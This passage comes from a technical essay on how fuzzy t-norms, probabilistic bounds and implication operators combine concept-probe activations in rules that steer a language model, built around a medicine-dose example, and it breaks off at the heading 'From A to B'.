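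Rules over concept activations are rarely chains of that kind, and in other rules the decay can lower the value merely because of the wording. Suppose a rule contains the condition "asks for a dose", with a value of 0.6. An auditor finds it unclear and adds "asks how much to take", which means practically the same and also has a value of 0.6. The conjunction of the two is 0.6 under Gödel logic, 0.36 under product logic and 0.2 under Łukasiewicz logic, so the clarification makes the rule much harder to trigger under the last two. Gödel logic uses the minimum, which is the only idempotent t-norm, meaning that "a and a" always has the same value as a.

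An operator who prefers the product for short rules can limit the damage in long ones by lowering the gate as the rule grows, although this leaves the double counting in place. Another option is the t-norm built above, with a copy of the product between 0.5 and 1. Ten concepts at 0.9 each lie 80% of the way up that interval, and 0.8 to the tenth power is about 0.11, so their conjunction is about 0.55. If every condition is above 0.5, the conjunction stays above 0.5 however long the rule is. But all the information about how well the message meets the rule is then in the small margin between 0.5 and 0.55.

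### The argument from "a and not-a"

Edgington's example of a ball between red and orange shows what can go wrong when the value of an "and" statement depends only on the values of its parts. A more general version of the argument needs only one concept and the word "not".

1. Some statements are half true. For a message about herbal tea, let "this message is about medicine" be true to degree 0.5, and call the statement a.
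2. The negation of a half-true statement is also half true, so not-a has the value 0.5.
3. "And" is truth-functional.
4. "a and a" adds nothing to a, so its value should be 0.5.
5. "a and not-a" is a contradiction, so its value should be 0.

By the first three premises, both compounds have the value 0.5 ∗ 0.5, whatever ∗ is. But the last two premises require their values to differ, so at least one premise must be false.

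Suppose a has truth value 0.5 and negation is 1 − a, so "not a" is also 0.5. Every t-norm then gives "a and a" the same value as "a and not a", although the first should be 0.5 and the second, a contradiction, should be 0. The Gödel t-norm gives 0.5, which is right only for "a and a". The Łukasiewicz t-norm gives 0, which is right only for the contradiction, and the product t-norm gives 0.25, which is right for neither.

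Critics of fuzzy logic give up truth-functionality. In *Vagueness, Truth and Logic* (1975), Fine argued that extended truth tables fail because they miss what he called penumbral connections, the logical relations that hold between statements even when each is a borderline case. He instead considers all the acceptable ways of making the vague words precise. Wherever one draws the line for "medicine", the herbal-tea message falls on one side or the other, so "a and not-a" is false for every such line, and "a and a" is true for exactly the lines that make a true.

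A fuzzy logician's most direct reply is to deny that a borderline contradiction is completely false. Alxatib, Pagin and Sauerland (2012) start from the finding that ordinary speakers accept some sentences of this form, such as "Joe is and isn't tall" said of a man of middling height. If "Joe is tall" has truth value a, the Gödel t-norm makes this sentence at most half true, since either a or 1 − a is at most 0.5, and half true seems a fair description of it. The evidence only partly supports truth tables, though. The analysis that Alxatib and colleagues propose is close to a fuzzy logic, but their "and" is intensional, so its result depends on more than the two truth values. Such judgements may also be weak evidence, because speakers who know how to use "tall" may have no settled practice for contradictions about borderline cases and may just be doing their best with an odd question.

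Another reply is that Łukasiewicz logic has two conjunctions. The strong one adds the shortfalls from 1, and the weak one takes the minimum. When a is 0.5, weak conjunction gives "a and a" the value 0.5 and strong conjunction gives "a and not-a" the value 0, so both intuitions hold if "and" is ambiguous. Robin Giles showed in 1974 that the two conjunctions have separate meanings, using a betting game summarised in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. A speaker pays one dollar for each simple statement that fails a test. For the running message, "medicine" fails 30% of the time and "asks for a dose" fails 40%. If the speaker asserts both and the opponent chooses one to test, the opponent will pick "asks for a dose". The expected loss is $0.40, and one minus that is 0.6, the value of the weak conjunction. If the speaker has to stand by both statements at once, the expected losses add up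 to $0.70, which leaves 0.3, the value of the strong conjunction.

So an operator can sensibly ask whether a rule should withstand the worst single challenge or all the challenges together. A weaker form of the argument still holds, because each conjunction treats "a and a" and "a and not-a" alike. Someone has to decide from the meaning of the concepts which conjunction to use in each case.

One can also deny that "a and a" must equal a. If each use of a partly true assumption weakens the conclusion, using it twice should weaken the conclusion more, and the fuzzy-logic treatment of the sorites paradox depends on this. I find it hard to see how that helps with a rule that lists the same concept twice by accident, because no reasoning relies on the concept twice there.

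The remaining reply is to deny that the negation of a half-true statement is half true. Gödel logic's native negation turns 0.5 into 0, so "a and not-a" comes to 0 while "a and a" stays at 0.5, as the argument requires. The drawback is that this same negation blocked the rule about fiction at a readout of 0.02.

A large set of concepts used in steering rules contains near-duplicates, such as "asks for a dose" and "asks how much to take", and near-opposites, such as "the patient is a small child" and "the patient is an adult". The person writing a rule can use the minimum for near-duplicates and the Łukasiewicz t-norm for near-opposites, but needs a source outside the logic to identify which pairs are which.

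### The pet-fish objection

Psychologists raised a different objection, to the rule that a conjunction can't have a higher value than its weakest part. In 1981 Daniel Osherson and Edward Smith argued that a guppy is a better example of a pet fish than it is of a pet or of a fish. *Conceptual Combination And Fuzzy Set Theory* (Smith and Osherson, 1982) illustrates the point with a guppy that has the value 0.70 as a pet and 0.80 as a fish. The minimum t-norm gives it 0.70 as a pet fish, and no other t-norm gives a higher value.

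The 1981 argument rested on the two psychologists' own intuitions, so they tested it with pictures of 48 objects. On a ten-point scale, one group of 20 people rated how good an example each picture was of an adjective such as "brown", another group rated it for a noun such as "apple", and a third rated it for the combination. In combinations like "brown apple", fitting the adjective makes something a worse example of the noun. For these, pictures that fitted the adjective averaged 6.93 for the adjective, 3.54 for the noun and 8.52 for the combination. Any t-norm would have capped the combination's average at 3.54.

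The minimum also failed for combinations like "unsliced apple", where Smith and Osherson had expected it to work because the adjective has little bearing on the noun. The combination scored 8.65, well above the 7.25 of its lower-rated part. They called the product rule "even wronger" than the minimum, since it predicts still lower ratings. The minimum fit the ratings for pictures that lacked the property, such as a brown apple rated as a "red apple", but mostly because people gave those ratings of zero, and Smith and Osherson did not consider this a sensitive test.

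Defenders of fuzzy logic answer that these ratings measure typicality, not truth. A penguin is an atypical bird, but "a penguin is a bird" is completely true. Similarly, a guppy is completely a pet, a fish and a pet fish, and every t-norm gives this result because 1 ∗ 1 = 1. The guppy may not be a good example, since later experiments found that people rate guppies no more typical of pet fish than of fish, although other combinations do show the effect. The distinction between typicality and truth answers the objection convincingly for guppies, but the objection still applies to any readout that measures typicality, as a probe trained on clear examples of a concept might.

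Another answer is that "brown apple" is not a plain conjunction, because the noun changes what the adjective means. Hampton's *Conceptual Combinations and Fuzzy Logic* gives the example of a large ant, which is much smaller than a small cat. To avoid this problem, Hampton used phrases that state the conjunction explicitly. People rated activities as sports, as games and as "a sport that is also a game", from −3 for clearly outside the category to +3 for clearly inside it.

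The ratings still exceeded the limit. People placed some activities in the conjunction that they did not place in one of its parts. A formula based on the product of the two ratings explained about 94% of the variation between items, but only after rescaling so that an item on the borderline of both categories was also on the borderline of the conjunction. Hampton suggests the geometric mean, the square root of ab, as the best approximation. For the running message it gives √0.42, or about 0.65, which is between the two activations. The geometric mean also lets a strong part make up for a weak one, so a message with 0.7 for "medicine" and 0.4 for "asks for a dose" gets 0.53 and would pass a gate at 0.5.

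The geometric mean is not a t-norm, because adding a completely true condition to a value of 0.49 raises it to 0.7. An operator could still use it, and its values don't decay in long rules if one takes the tenth root for ten concepts. But it lets a high value for one condition compensate for a low value for another. Hampton compares this to a flat-hunter who wants at least 80 square metres within an hour of work, and who accepts 70 square metres because the commute is only 30 minutes. Such compensation is sensible when choosing a flat, but in a safety rule it would allow strong evidence that a message is about medicine to substitute for evidence that anyone is asking for a dose.

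The guppy example requires a conjunction that can exceed the larger of its parts, which even the geometric mean cannot do. Some fuzzy logics allow this by dropping the condition that 1 is neutral. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes conjunctions called uninorms, whose neutral value is lower than 1. Hampton uses one of them, ab/(ab + (1 − a)(1 − b)), for a different purpose, to calculate how important an attribute such as having gills is to a combined concept. Its neutral value is 0.5, so parts above 0.5 strengthen each other. The guppy gets 0.56/0.62, or about 0.90, as a pet fish. But if we read the apple ratings as tenths, the same formula gives the brown apple only about 0.55, while people's ratings put it at 0.85. For the running message it gives 0.78, more than either activation, which is odd for a condition that is supposed to require both.

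Changing the logic more radically does not remove the difficulty either. Kamp and Partee (1995), in *Prototype theory and compositionality*, argue that replacing fuzzy logic with an approach like Fine's removes most of the problems Osherson and Smith found. But under that approach, something still cannot be a "striped apple" to a higher degree than it is striped or than it is an apple. The probability of a conjunction also cannot exceed the probability of either conjunct, so the pet-fish objection gives no reason to prefer probability to a t-norm.

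Hampton concludes that searching for a better function is misguided, because the right one depends on what the concepts contain. In one of his studies, 74% of one group called a tree house a dwelling, and 20% of a second group said it was not a building. Yet everyone in a third group called it "a dwelling that is not a building". No function that works for sports and games would predict this. His own model merges the typical attributes of the two concepts, drops those that conflict and adds new ones from general knowledge. For example, a typical pet is warm and cuddly and a typical fish lives in a river or the sea, but a pet fish is neither cuddly nor wild, and it lives in a tank.

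These findings concern people's judgements and do not establish that readouts from a network combine in the same way. Schwalbe and colleagues apply t-norms to readouts in rules such as "heads and limbs belong to a person", where the concepts name separate things in a picture and the connectives have a fairly plain meaning. T-norms are more likely to fail in rules about the content of a message. Hampton points out that many combinations depend on an unstated relation between their parts, as when a gas cooker is a cooker that uses gas. "A request for a dose of medicine" also depends on such a relation. If someone mentions headache tablets and then asks how much fertiliser to put on a lawn, the message is partly about medicine and contains a request for a dose, so no t-norm will separate it from the messages the operator had in mind.

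## Conjunction in probabilistic logics

If 0.7 and 0.6 are degrees of belief, the person operating the steering rule wants to know the probability that the message is about medicine and also asks for a dose. The two activations limit this probability to a range. For some messages, the range is narrow enough to determine whether the rule fires.

### Weights on complete assignments

In *Probabilistic Logic*, Nilsson (1986) defined the probability of a formula using possible worlds. A possible world assigns "true" or "false" to every statement in question. The two concepts "medicine" and "asks for a dose" give four possible worlds: both hold, only the first holds, only the second holds, or neither holds. A probability distribution gives each world a weight of at least 0, and the weights add up to 1. The probability of a formula is the total weight of the worlds in which it is true.

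Suppose the four weights are 0.5, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.2, in that order. "Medicine" is true in the first two assignments, so its probability is 0.7. "Asks for a dose" is true in the first and third, so its probability is 0.6. The conjunction has probability 0.5, and "medicine or asks for a dose" has probability 0.8.

Each assignment obeys classical logic, so a contradiction is true in none of them and always has probability 0. For the herbal-tea message, where a has the value 0.5, "a and a" has probability 0.5 and "a and not-a" has probability 0. This avoids the conflict that arises with truth tables, but only if 0.5 is a degree of belief. If it is a degree of truth, there is no unknown answer to spread the weights over, although Fine's acceptable ways of drawing the line could replace the assignments.

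Nilsson calls the probability of a sentence its truth value, which would make his system a many-valued logic. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic and Probability* (2013), Alfred Tarski and Ernest Adams rejected that description, because probability is not truth-functional. The system has the same valid arguments as classical logic. If the premises of a valid argument all have probability 1, so does the conclusion.

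### The range that 0.7 and 0.6 leave open

Let x be the weight of the assignment in which both concepts hold. "Medicine" has a total weight of 0.7 and "asks for a dose" has 0.6, so "medicine" alone has 0.7 − x and "asks for a dose" alone has 0.6 − x. The assignment in which neither holds has the remaining weight, 1 − x − (0.7 − x) − (0.6 − x) = x − 0.3. No weight can be negative, so x is at least 0.3 and at most 0.6.

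| | Greatest conflict | Independence | Greatest overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both concepts | 0.30 | 0.42 | 0.60 |
| Only "medicine" | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.10 |
| Only "asks for a dose" | 0.30 | 0.18 | 0 |
| Neither | 0 | 0.12 | 0.30 |

In all three columns, "medicine" has probability 0.7 and "asks for a dose" has probability 0.6. For any two probabilities a and b, the same steps show that the conjunction's probability lies between the Fréchet bounds, max(0, a + b − 1) and min(a, b).

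A theorem of Patrick Suppes extends the result to longer rules. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy states it in terms of uncertainty, which is 1 minus probability. The uncertainty of a valid argument's conclusion can't exceed the sum of its premises' uncertainties. The conjunction follows from "medicine" and "asks for a dose", so its uncertainty is at most 0.3 + 0.4 = 0.7. Each concept also follows from the conjunction, so the conjunction is at least as uncertain as either of them. With ten concepts at 0.95, the uncertainties add up to 0.5, and the conjunction can have any probability from 0.5 to 0.95. With ten at 0.9, it can have any probability from 0 to 0.9.

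With a gate at 0.5, the activations alone do not determine whether the rule should fire on the running message. They do for the earlier message with activations of 0.95 and 0.45. Its conjunction has a probability between 0.40 and 0.45 under any dependence, so the rule should not fire. For two concepts, the width of this range is the distance from the more extreme activation to the nearer of 0 and 1. Whatever the dependence, the gate opens if both activations are at least 0.75 and stays shut if either is below 0.5. Other messages may require the operator to know more about the dependence. For those, an operator who would rather steer too often than miss a request could use the upper bound.

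### What a t-norm assumes about dependence

The top row of the table shows the values of the three basic t-norms at 0.7 and 0.6. The Łukasiewicz t-norm equals the joint probability of two concepts that overlap as little as their probabilities allow. The product equals the joint probability of independent concepts, and the Gödel minimum equals that of concepts that overlap as much as possible. So anyone who applies one of these t-norms to probabilities is making an assumption about how the concepts depend on each other, perhaps without noticing. Using the t-norm with a copy of the product between 0.5 and 1, which gave 0.54, amounts to assuming a fairly strong overlap.

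Different messages call for different assumptions. In "How many drops should I add?", the drops could be eye drops or food colouring. If they are eye drops, the message is about medicine and asks for a dose, and if they are food colouring, neither concept applies. Whether each concept applies depends on the same unknown fact, so the two overlap. But suppose the message is only a fragment, which could come from either a leaflet about a medicine or a question about how much fertiliser to use. Then each concept tends to hold when the other fails. The two concepts surely go together across all messages, but the table for a single message depends on what remains uncertain once the internal state is known.

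The Łukasiewicz t-norm can also produce inconsistent probabilities when used throughout a set of rules. If three concepts each have probability 0.5, the t-norm gives every pair a joint probability of 0. The three concepts would then be mutually exclusive, which is impossible because their probabilities add up to 1.5. Greatest conflict is possible for any one of the pairs but not for all three at once, whereas independence and greatest overlap can each hold across any number of concepts.

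The product can also disagree with probability when the concepts are independent. The formula "medicine and (medicine or asks for a dose)" is true in exactly the cases where "medicine" is true, so its probability is 0.7. In product logic, the "or" has a value of 0.88, and multiplying that by 0.7 gives 0.616. This is wrong because "medicine" occurs in both halves of the formula, so the halves are not independent even if the concepts are.

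### The cost of a full treatment

For a single pair of concepts, an operator can measure the joint probability directly, which amounts to calibrating the pair instead of each concept. Suppose the operator collects 200 messages with activations near 0.7 and 0.6, and annotators find both concepts in 104 of them. The joint probability for such messages is then about 0.52, and the gate at 0.5 opens. The operator could also train a third probe on the conjunction. Either way, every new rule needs new labelled data, which removes much of the appeal of rules that people can change without retraining anything.

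A complete joint model covers every possible rule by giving a weight to each of the 2ⁿ assignments of n concepts, and all but one of these weights are free. Two concepts therefore need 3 numbers, ten need 1,023 and twenty need about a million. Bayesian networks and similar models need far fewer because they assume that each concept depends directly on only a few others, but someone still has to choose those dependencies and estimate their strengths.

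When the data allow several distributions, Nilsson describes choosing the one with the greatest entropy, because it adds the least information to what is already known. For the running message, the entropy is greatest where (0.7 − x)(0.6 − x) = x(x − 0.3), whose only solution is x = 0.42. Independence gives the same value, 0.7 × 0.6, so maximum entropy is equivalent to assuming independence when only the two activations are known. It gives no evidence that the concepts are independent, and an operator who knows that people usually ask for doses of medicines knows more than the two activations.

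Even with a joint model, computing a formula's probability requires adding up the weights of all the assignments that satisfy it, a task called weighted model counting. This is #P-hard in general, meaning at least as hard as any problem of counting solutions whose correctness is easy to check. It remains #P-hard when the concepts are independent, because the formula alone can make it hard.

Exact methods rewrite the formula so that the parts joined by "or" exclude one another and the parts joined by "and" share no concepts. Adding and multiplying probabilities then gives the right answer. For example, "medicine or asks for a dose" becomes "medicine, or else no medicine but a request for a dose", which for independent concepts has probability 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.88. The calculation takes time proportional to the length of the rewritten formula, but that formula can be exponentially longer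 than the original. *Where to Approximate in Neurosymbolic Inference?* (2026) reports that no existing exact tool can handle the rules of a 9 × 9 Sudoku in reasonable time.

A steering rule is much smaller. A rule with five concepts has 32 assignments, and a computer can add up their weights instantly. For short rules, the missing joint model is a more serious obstacle than computing time.

### Independence as a shortcut

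Most systems that combine neural networks with probabilistic logic avoid modeling the concepts jointly by assuming they are independent given the input. The network then outputs one probability per concept, and the weight of an assignment is the product of the probabilities of its individual truth values. One such method, semantic loss, penalizes a network by the negative logarithm of the probability that its outputs satisfy a given constraint. Another, DeepProbLog, is a programming language in which neural networks supply the probabilities of basic facts and logical rules derive the rest.

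Statements derived from independent facts need not be independent themselves. The survey by Marra and colleagues includes a program in which a burglary has probability 0.1, an earthquake has probability 0.05, and either one sets off an alarm. The alarm therefore rings with probability 1 − 0.9 × 0.95 = 0.145. If it rings, Mary hears it and calls with probability 0.3, and John with probability 0.6. The probability that both call is 0.145 × 0.3 × 0.6, or about 0.026. Multiplying the overall probabilities of the two calls, 0.0435 and 0.087, gives only about 0.004, because it counts the alarm's probability twice.

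An operator could treat the two concepts in the steering rule like the two calls. Suppose a hidden fact, "the user wants treatment", has probability 0.5. If it holds, each concept has probability 0.95, and if it doesn't, "medicine" has 0.45 and "asks for a dose" has 0.25. The concepts then have overall probabilities of 0.7 and 0.6, as before, but their joint probability is 0.5 × 0.95 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.45 × 0.25, or about 0.51, which is just enough to open the gate. The result depends entirely on these probabilities, which would have to come from data.

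A more drastic shortcut also treats the parts of a formula as independent even when they share concepts, as product logic did with the repeated "medicine". *Where to Approximate in Neurosymbolic Inference?* describes product-based fuzzy systems as probabilistic systems that ignore all dependencies. Sudoku shows how large the error can be. Its rules consist of 810 conditions, each requiring two particular cells to differ. For a randomly filled board, each condition holds with probability 8/9. If the conditions were independent, about 7 × 10³⁵ of the 9⁸¹ possible boards would be valid. The true number is about 6.67 × 10²¹, so the estimate is too high by a factor of roughly 10¹⁴. In the paper's experiments, which encoded the rules differently, the shortcut estimated close to zero valid boards.

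Networks can still learn well from such poor estimates. In the same experiments, networks trained with the shortcut recognised close to 99% of the digits in Sudoku boards, about as many as networks trained with more exact methods. They did much worse on long additions, because the shortcut allows the carry out of one column to differ from the carry into the next. Training only needs the estimate to push the network in a useful direction, but a gate compares the value itself with 0.5, so good training results are no reason to trust the shortcut in a gate.

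### The dispute over independence

Researchers disagree about how much harm the independence assumption does, even where the probability calculation is otherwise exact. The criticism comes mainly from van Krieken, Minervini and colleagues (2024), in *On the Independence Assumption in Neurosymbolic Learning*. Their example is a traffic light whose red and green lamps are never on together. If a network gives the lamps independent probabilities r and g, the constraint holds with probability 1 − rg, which is 1 only if r or g is 0. A network that fully satisfies the constraint must therefore be certain that one particular lamp is off, so it cannot represent the belief that exactly one lamp is on and that either is equally likely. Van Krieken and colleagues proved more generally that an independent distribution satisfies a constraint with probability 1 only if it is certain of enough concepts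 to guarantee the constraint. They concluded that training with such constraints makes networks overconfident.

Faronius and Zuidberg Dos Martires (2025) replied in *Independence Is Not an Issue in Neurosymbolic AI* that the fault lay in the training, which had used only examples that obey the constraint. They represented the lamps by images of handwritten digits, 1 for on and 0 for off, and added examples in which both lamps were on. Networks with independent outputs then learned to recognise each lamp almost perfectly, although the labels only recorded whether the pair obeyed the constraint. Without the added examples, the networks predicted "both off" for every input. A network with one output for each of the four combinations, which can represent any dependence between the lamps, did worse than the independent ones. It put most of its probability on the same permitted combination for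 every permitted pair.

Van Krieken, Minervini and colleagues (2025) answered a few months later in *Neurosymbolic Reasoning Shortcuts under the Independence Assumption*. In the traffic-light task, the label "violation" reveals that both lamps are on, but no label in their task reveals the input. Each input is a pair of digits, 0 or 1, and the label only records whether the digits differ. A network that reads every 0 as 1 and every 1 as 0 therefore gets all the labels right. In all 20 training runs with independent outputs, the network learned the labels, but in 11 it learned the swapped digits with high confidence.

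An independent network can't represent being unsure only between "0 and 1" and "1 and 0" in this task. It would have to give each digit a probability of 0.5, which puts 0.25 on each of the four combinations and gives the label a probability of 0.5. With a different training loss, a network with one output per combination learned to divide its probability equally between "0 and 1" and "1 and 0". But on the traffic-light task that network identified only 76% of the digits correctly, compared with 99.9% for independent outputs. A third design, which predicts one digit and then the other given the first, reached 89% with the same loss. On the task with swapped digits, the average gap between its confidence and its accuracy was 10 percentage points, compared with 55 for the independent network. Allowing for dependence therefore helps a network represent uncertainty, but the network and loss must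 be chosen more carefully.

*Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (2025), an introduction to the field, takes these results as a reason to use methods that don't assume independence. Marra, Genevès and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges, Opportunities, and Misconceptions in Neurosymbolic AI*, call independence "a modelling choice" and consider the criticism relevant only to models that make it. They point out, as do Faronius and Zuidberg Dos Martires, that a DeepProbLog program can express dependence through shared causes, as in the alarm example. The critics accept this but observe that the standard test problems come with fixed programs, and nobody adds such causes to them. The two sides now seem to disagree more about which cases are typical than about the mathematics.

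For rules over concept activations, the danger of swapped concepts is small because people usually train probes on labels for each concept separately, but the limit on what independent outputs can express remains. Suppose "medicine" and "asks for a dose" both have an activation of 0.5. If the message is certain to contain exactly one of the two concepts, the probability of both is 0. If it contains either both or neither, like the question about the drops, the probability of both is 0.5. Each readout is 0.5 in both cases, so better calibration of each one would not distinguish the cases.

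### Two-layer logics

The two-layer logic of Hájek, Godo and Esteva lets an operator reason about probabilities without assuming how the events depend on each other. In its outer layer, "probably medical, and probably a request for a dose" had the value 0.3. This is also the lowest probability the conjunction can have, because the Łukasiewicz t-norm and the lower Fréchet bound are the same formula.

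With Łukasiewicz conjunction as the outer "and", one can always infer "probably both A and B" from "probably A, and probably B" without overstating the conclusion. If A has probability 0.6 and B has probability 0.7, the probability of both can be as low as 0.3. The minimum would give the premise a value of 0.6 and the product would give it 0.42, so neither is safe. Łukasiewicz conjunction is the largest t-norm for which the inference is safe however A and B depend on each other. Łukasiewicz connectives also add and subtract, so the logic can express the law that the probability of "A or B" is the probability of A plus that of B, minus that of both.

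The separation is useful when a rule mixes uncertain facts with vague ones. Suppose the operator wants to steer the model when a message is probably a request for a dose of medicine and its tone is urgent. "Medicine" and "asks for a dose" are yes-or-no statements, so they are joined in the inner layer, and the operator has measured their joint probability as 0.52. Urgency has a degree of, say, 0.8. The outer layer combines the two values, giving 0.52 by the minimum or 0.32 by the Łukasiewicz t-norm. Including urgency slightly extends the original logic, whose outer layer contains only statements with "probably".

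The combined value is the degree to which the whole condition holds. It is not a probability, so the operator can't use it to predict how many false alarms the rule will cause.

### Whether readouts behave like probabilities

All of this assumes that the readouts obey the laws of probability, which training a probe does not guarantee. One piece of evidence comes from *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, in which Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained probes to detect from a language model's internal state whether the statement it had just processed was true. They trained the probes on simple statements, such as "The salmon is a fish", on six topics that included cities, inventors and chemical symbols, then tested them on negated and compound statements.

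Bao and colleagues evaluated the probes by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen true statement gets a higher score than a randomly chosen false one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. All the probes reached 1.0 on simple statements about animals. When the researchers replaced the model's weights with random ones, the probes reached only 0.50 to 0.58, so their original scores depended on something the model learned in training.

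Probes often failed on negation in the weaker models. Bao and colleagues trained probes on affirmative statements, tested them on the negated versions and counted any AUROC above 0.5 as a success. This threshold is lenient, since a probe with an AUROC of 0.55 still ranks 45% of the pairs wrongly. The probes succeeded on none of the six topics with Llama-2-7B, on four with Llama-3.1-8B, and on all six with the largest instruction-tuned model, Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. For "and" and "or", they trained probes on both affirmative and negated statements. With Llama-3.1-8B, all four types of probe then succeeded on both kinds of compound, though they did noticeably better on "and" than on "or" in three topics.

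Even a perfect AUROC would not show that the scores are coherent, meaning that some probability distribution could produce them all, because AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. Suppose a probe gives 0.9 to every true statement and 0.6 to every false one, whether negated or not. Its AUROC is 1, but the scores of a statement and its negation add up to 1.5 instead of 1. Suppose the same probe gives 0.95 to true conjunctions and 0.92 to false ones. Its AUROC on conjunctions is also 1, but every false conjunction has a part that scores 0.6, so its own score of 0.92 is far above the upper Fréchet bound. Bao and colleagues also measured calibration, but on question-answering tasks, not on the compounds.

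This study also tests a different kind of conjunction from the one in the steering rule. The truth probes read one feature, truth, from different texts, and the model has to interpret the word "and" in the text. The operator reads two features from the same text and adds the "and" afterwards. A model could process the word "and" perfectly and still have readouts for "medicine" and "asks for a dose" that are inconsistent with each other.

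Testing the operator's readouts directly requires a third probe, trained on whether a message contains both concepts. For each new message, its output should lie within the Fréchet bounds set by the two single-concept readouts. If the third probe outputs 0.66 for the message in the running example, it exceeds the upper bound of 0.6, and the three numbers cannot all be right. Nilsson suggests moving such inconsistent values to a nearby consistent point. Here, the nearest such point leaves "medicine" at 0.7 and sets both "asks for a dose" and the conjunction to 0.63. This correction makes the numbers consistent but doesn't identify which probe was wrong.

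When one concept includes another, a similar check needs no third probe. Kilicdere and colleagues give the example of an image classifier that assigns high confidence to "maple" but not to "tree", although every maple is a tree. They added a training penalty for such conflicts. The labels for the steering rule's third probe need care, because Smith and Osherson's raters often scored a combination above one of its parts. Annotators who judge how typical a message is of "a request for a dose of medicine" may do the same, and a probe trained on their ratings would break the upper bound even if it reproduced them accurately.

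## Implication between concepts

The steering rule uses "if" to give a conditional instruction. No readout measures "steer towards caution", so the operator needs a value only for the condition. Other rules connect two concepts, such as "if the message names a drug, it is about medicine". Both concepts have activations, and the rule as a whole can also have a value.

### Three uses of "if A then B"

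Suppose the rule is that a message that names a drug is about medicine, and for some message "names a drug" reads 0.9 but "medicine" reads only 0.1. An operator who treats the rule as a constraint concludes that a readout or the network is wrong, and flags the message. An operator who treats it as a step of inference trusts the 0.9 and raises the value for "medicine". An operator who treats it as a statistical regularity, such as "95% of messages that name a drug are about medicine", counts one exception and changes neither value.

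The survey by Marra and colleagues finds inference steps in proof-based systems and constraints in model-based systems. Proof-based systems apply a rule in one direction, from known facts to new ones, as ActivationReasoning does. Model-based systems look for truth values that satisfy all the rules together, and neither side of a rule has priority. Schwalbe and colleagues apply the rule "heads and limbs belong to a person" to image detectors as a constraint. If a detector finds a limb but no person, this suggests that it has missed a pedestrian.

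### Definitions

Each of the three basic t-norms has its own implication, the residuum. For values a and b, the residuum is the largest c for which a ∗ c does not exceed b. If a is at most b, then c can be 1 under every t-norm. If a is larger than b, the answer depends on the t-norm:

- Gödel: min(a, c) stays within b only if c is at most b, so the residuum is b.
- Product: ac stays within b if c is at most b/a.
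- Łukasiewicz: a + c − 1 stays within b if c is at most 1 − a + b.

Material implication defines "A implies B" as "not A, or B", where "not A" has the value 1 − a and "or" is each logic's own disjunction. This gives max(1 − a, b) in Gödel logic, 1 − a + ab in product logic, and the same function as the residuum in Łukasiewicz logic.

For the running message, the residuum of "if it is about medicine, it asks for a dose" is 0.6 under Gödel, 0.86 under product and 0.9 under Łukasiewicz. The material implications, in the same order, are 0.6, 0.72 and 0.9.

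The 2002 entry on fuzzy logic in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls material implications "logically less interesting" than residua. One defect of material implications is that "if A then A" need not be completely true, whereas every residuum gives it the value 1. With A at 0.7, material implication gives it the value 0.7 in Gödel logic and 0.79 in product logic, so a monitor could raise an alarm over a rule that cannot be broken.

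Residua have the odd consequence that at least one of "if A then B" and "if B then A" is always completely true, whatever the concepts are, because either a ≤ b or b ≤ a. "If the message asks for a dose, it is about medicine" gets the value 1 just because its first part has the value 0.6 and its second part 0.7. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Logic of Conditionals* traces the classical version of this complaint to Hugh MacColl in 1908. With material implication, either "if John is a physician, he is red-haired" or "if John is red-haired, he is a physician" has to be true.

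The conditional probability of B given A is the joint probability of A and B divided by the probability of A. For the running message, the joint probability can be anything from 0.3 to 0.6, so the probability of "asks for a dose" given "medicine" lies between 0.3/0.7 = 0.43 and 0.6/0.7 = 0.86. The operator measured a joint probability of 0.52, which gives 0.74. The upper end of the range, 0.86, is also the value of the product's residuum. Applied to probabilities, that residuum always gives the highest conditional probability that the two activations allow.

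### Two concepts that are both almost absent

The definitions disagree most when neither concept is present. The table shows the value of "if A then B" for two messages whose activations for each concept differ by at most 0.01.

| | A 0.02, B 0.01 | A 0.01, B 0.02 |
|---|---|---|
| Gödel residuum | 0.01 | 1 |
| Product residuum | 0.50 | 1 |
| Łukasiewicz (both versions) | 0.99 | 1 |
| Gödel material implication | 0.98 | 0.99 |
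| Product material implication | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| Conditional probability | 0 to 0.50 | 0 to 1 |

Gödel's residuum jumps where the two activations cross. If B stays at 0.01 and A rises past it, the value of A → B drops from 1 to 0.01. The drop is 1 − b, where b is B's activation, so it is small when both concepts are clearly present and close to 1 when both are nearly absent. The product residuum has no such jump between positive activations, but it depends on their ratio, which a tiny change in either activation can alter greatly near zero. When one activation changes, the Łukasiewicz implication changes by at most the same amount. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Łukasiewicz logic is the only t-norm logic in which every connective, including implication, is continuous.

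These cases are common, because most messages have nothing to do with a given pair of concepts. Suppose both readouts on such messages are noise, spread evenly and independently between 0 and 0.04. A then exceeds B in half of the messages, and the Gödel residuum is below 0.04 in all of those. The product residuum is below 0.5 in a quarter of the messages, while the Łukasiewicz residuum never falls below 0.96. Schwalbe and colleagues warn of this instability in the Gödel and product residua. It is a serious problem for their monitor, which raises an alarm wherever the rule's value is low.

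SAE units help somewhat, because two inactive units both output exactly 0, and every residuum is then 1. (A program that computes b/a has to handle this case separately to avoid dividing by zero.) But if A is at 0.02 and B is at 0, the Gödel and product residua are both 0.

The stable implications are stable because they count a rule as satisfied whenever A is absent. This is harmless when the rule is used to trigger an alarm, but misleading when it is used to compute a statistic. Suppose 10 of 1,000 messages are about medicine and none of the 10 asks for a dose. The material implication "if medicine, then asks for a dose" holds in 990 messages, or 99%, while the conditional probability that a message about medicine asks for a dose is 0. Schwalbe and colleagues encounter the same problem when they average a rule's truth value over the pixels of a picture, and they recommend averaging only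 over the region the rule is about.

Conditional probability also has a version for graded concepts, which Giordano and Theseider Dupré (2020) take from Lotfi Zadeh in *Weighted defeasible knowledge bases and a multipreference semantics*. If all messages count equally, it is the sum of the smaller of A and B in each message, divided by the sum of A. For the running message and the earlier one at 0.95 and 0.45, this gives (0.6 + 0.45)/(0.7 + 0.95) = 0.64. Adding a hundred messages with A at 0.02 and B at 0.01 lowers the result to 0.56, but raises the average Łukasiewicz implication from 0.70 to 0.98.

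### From A to B

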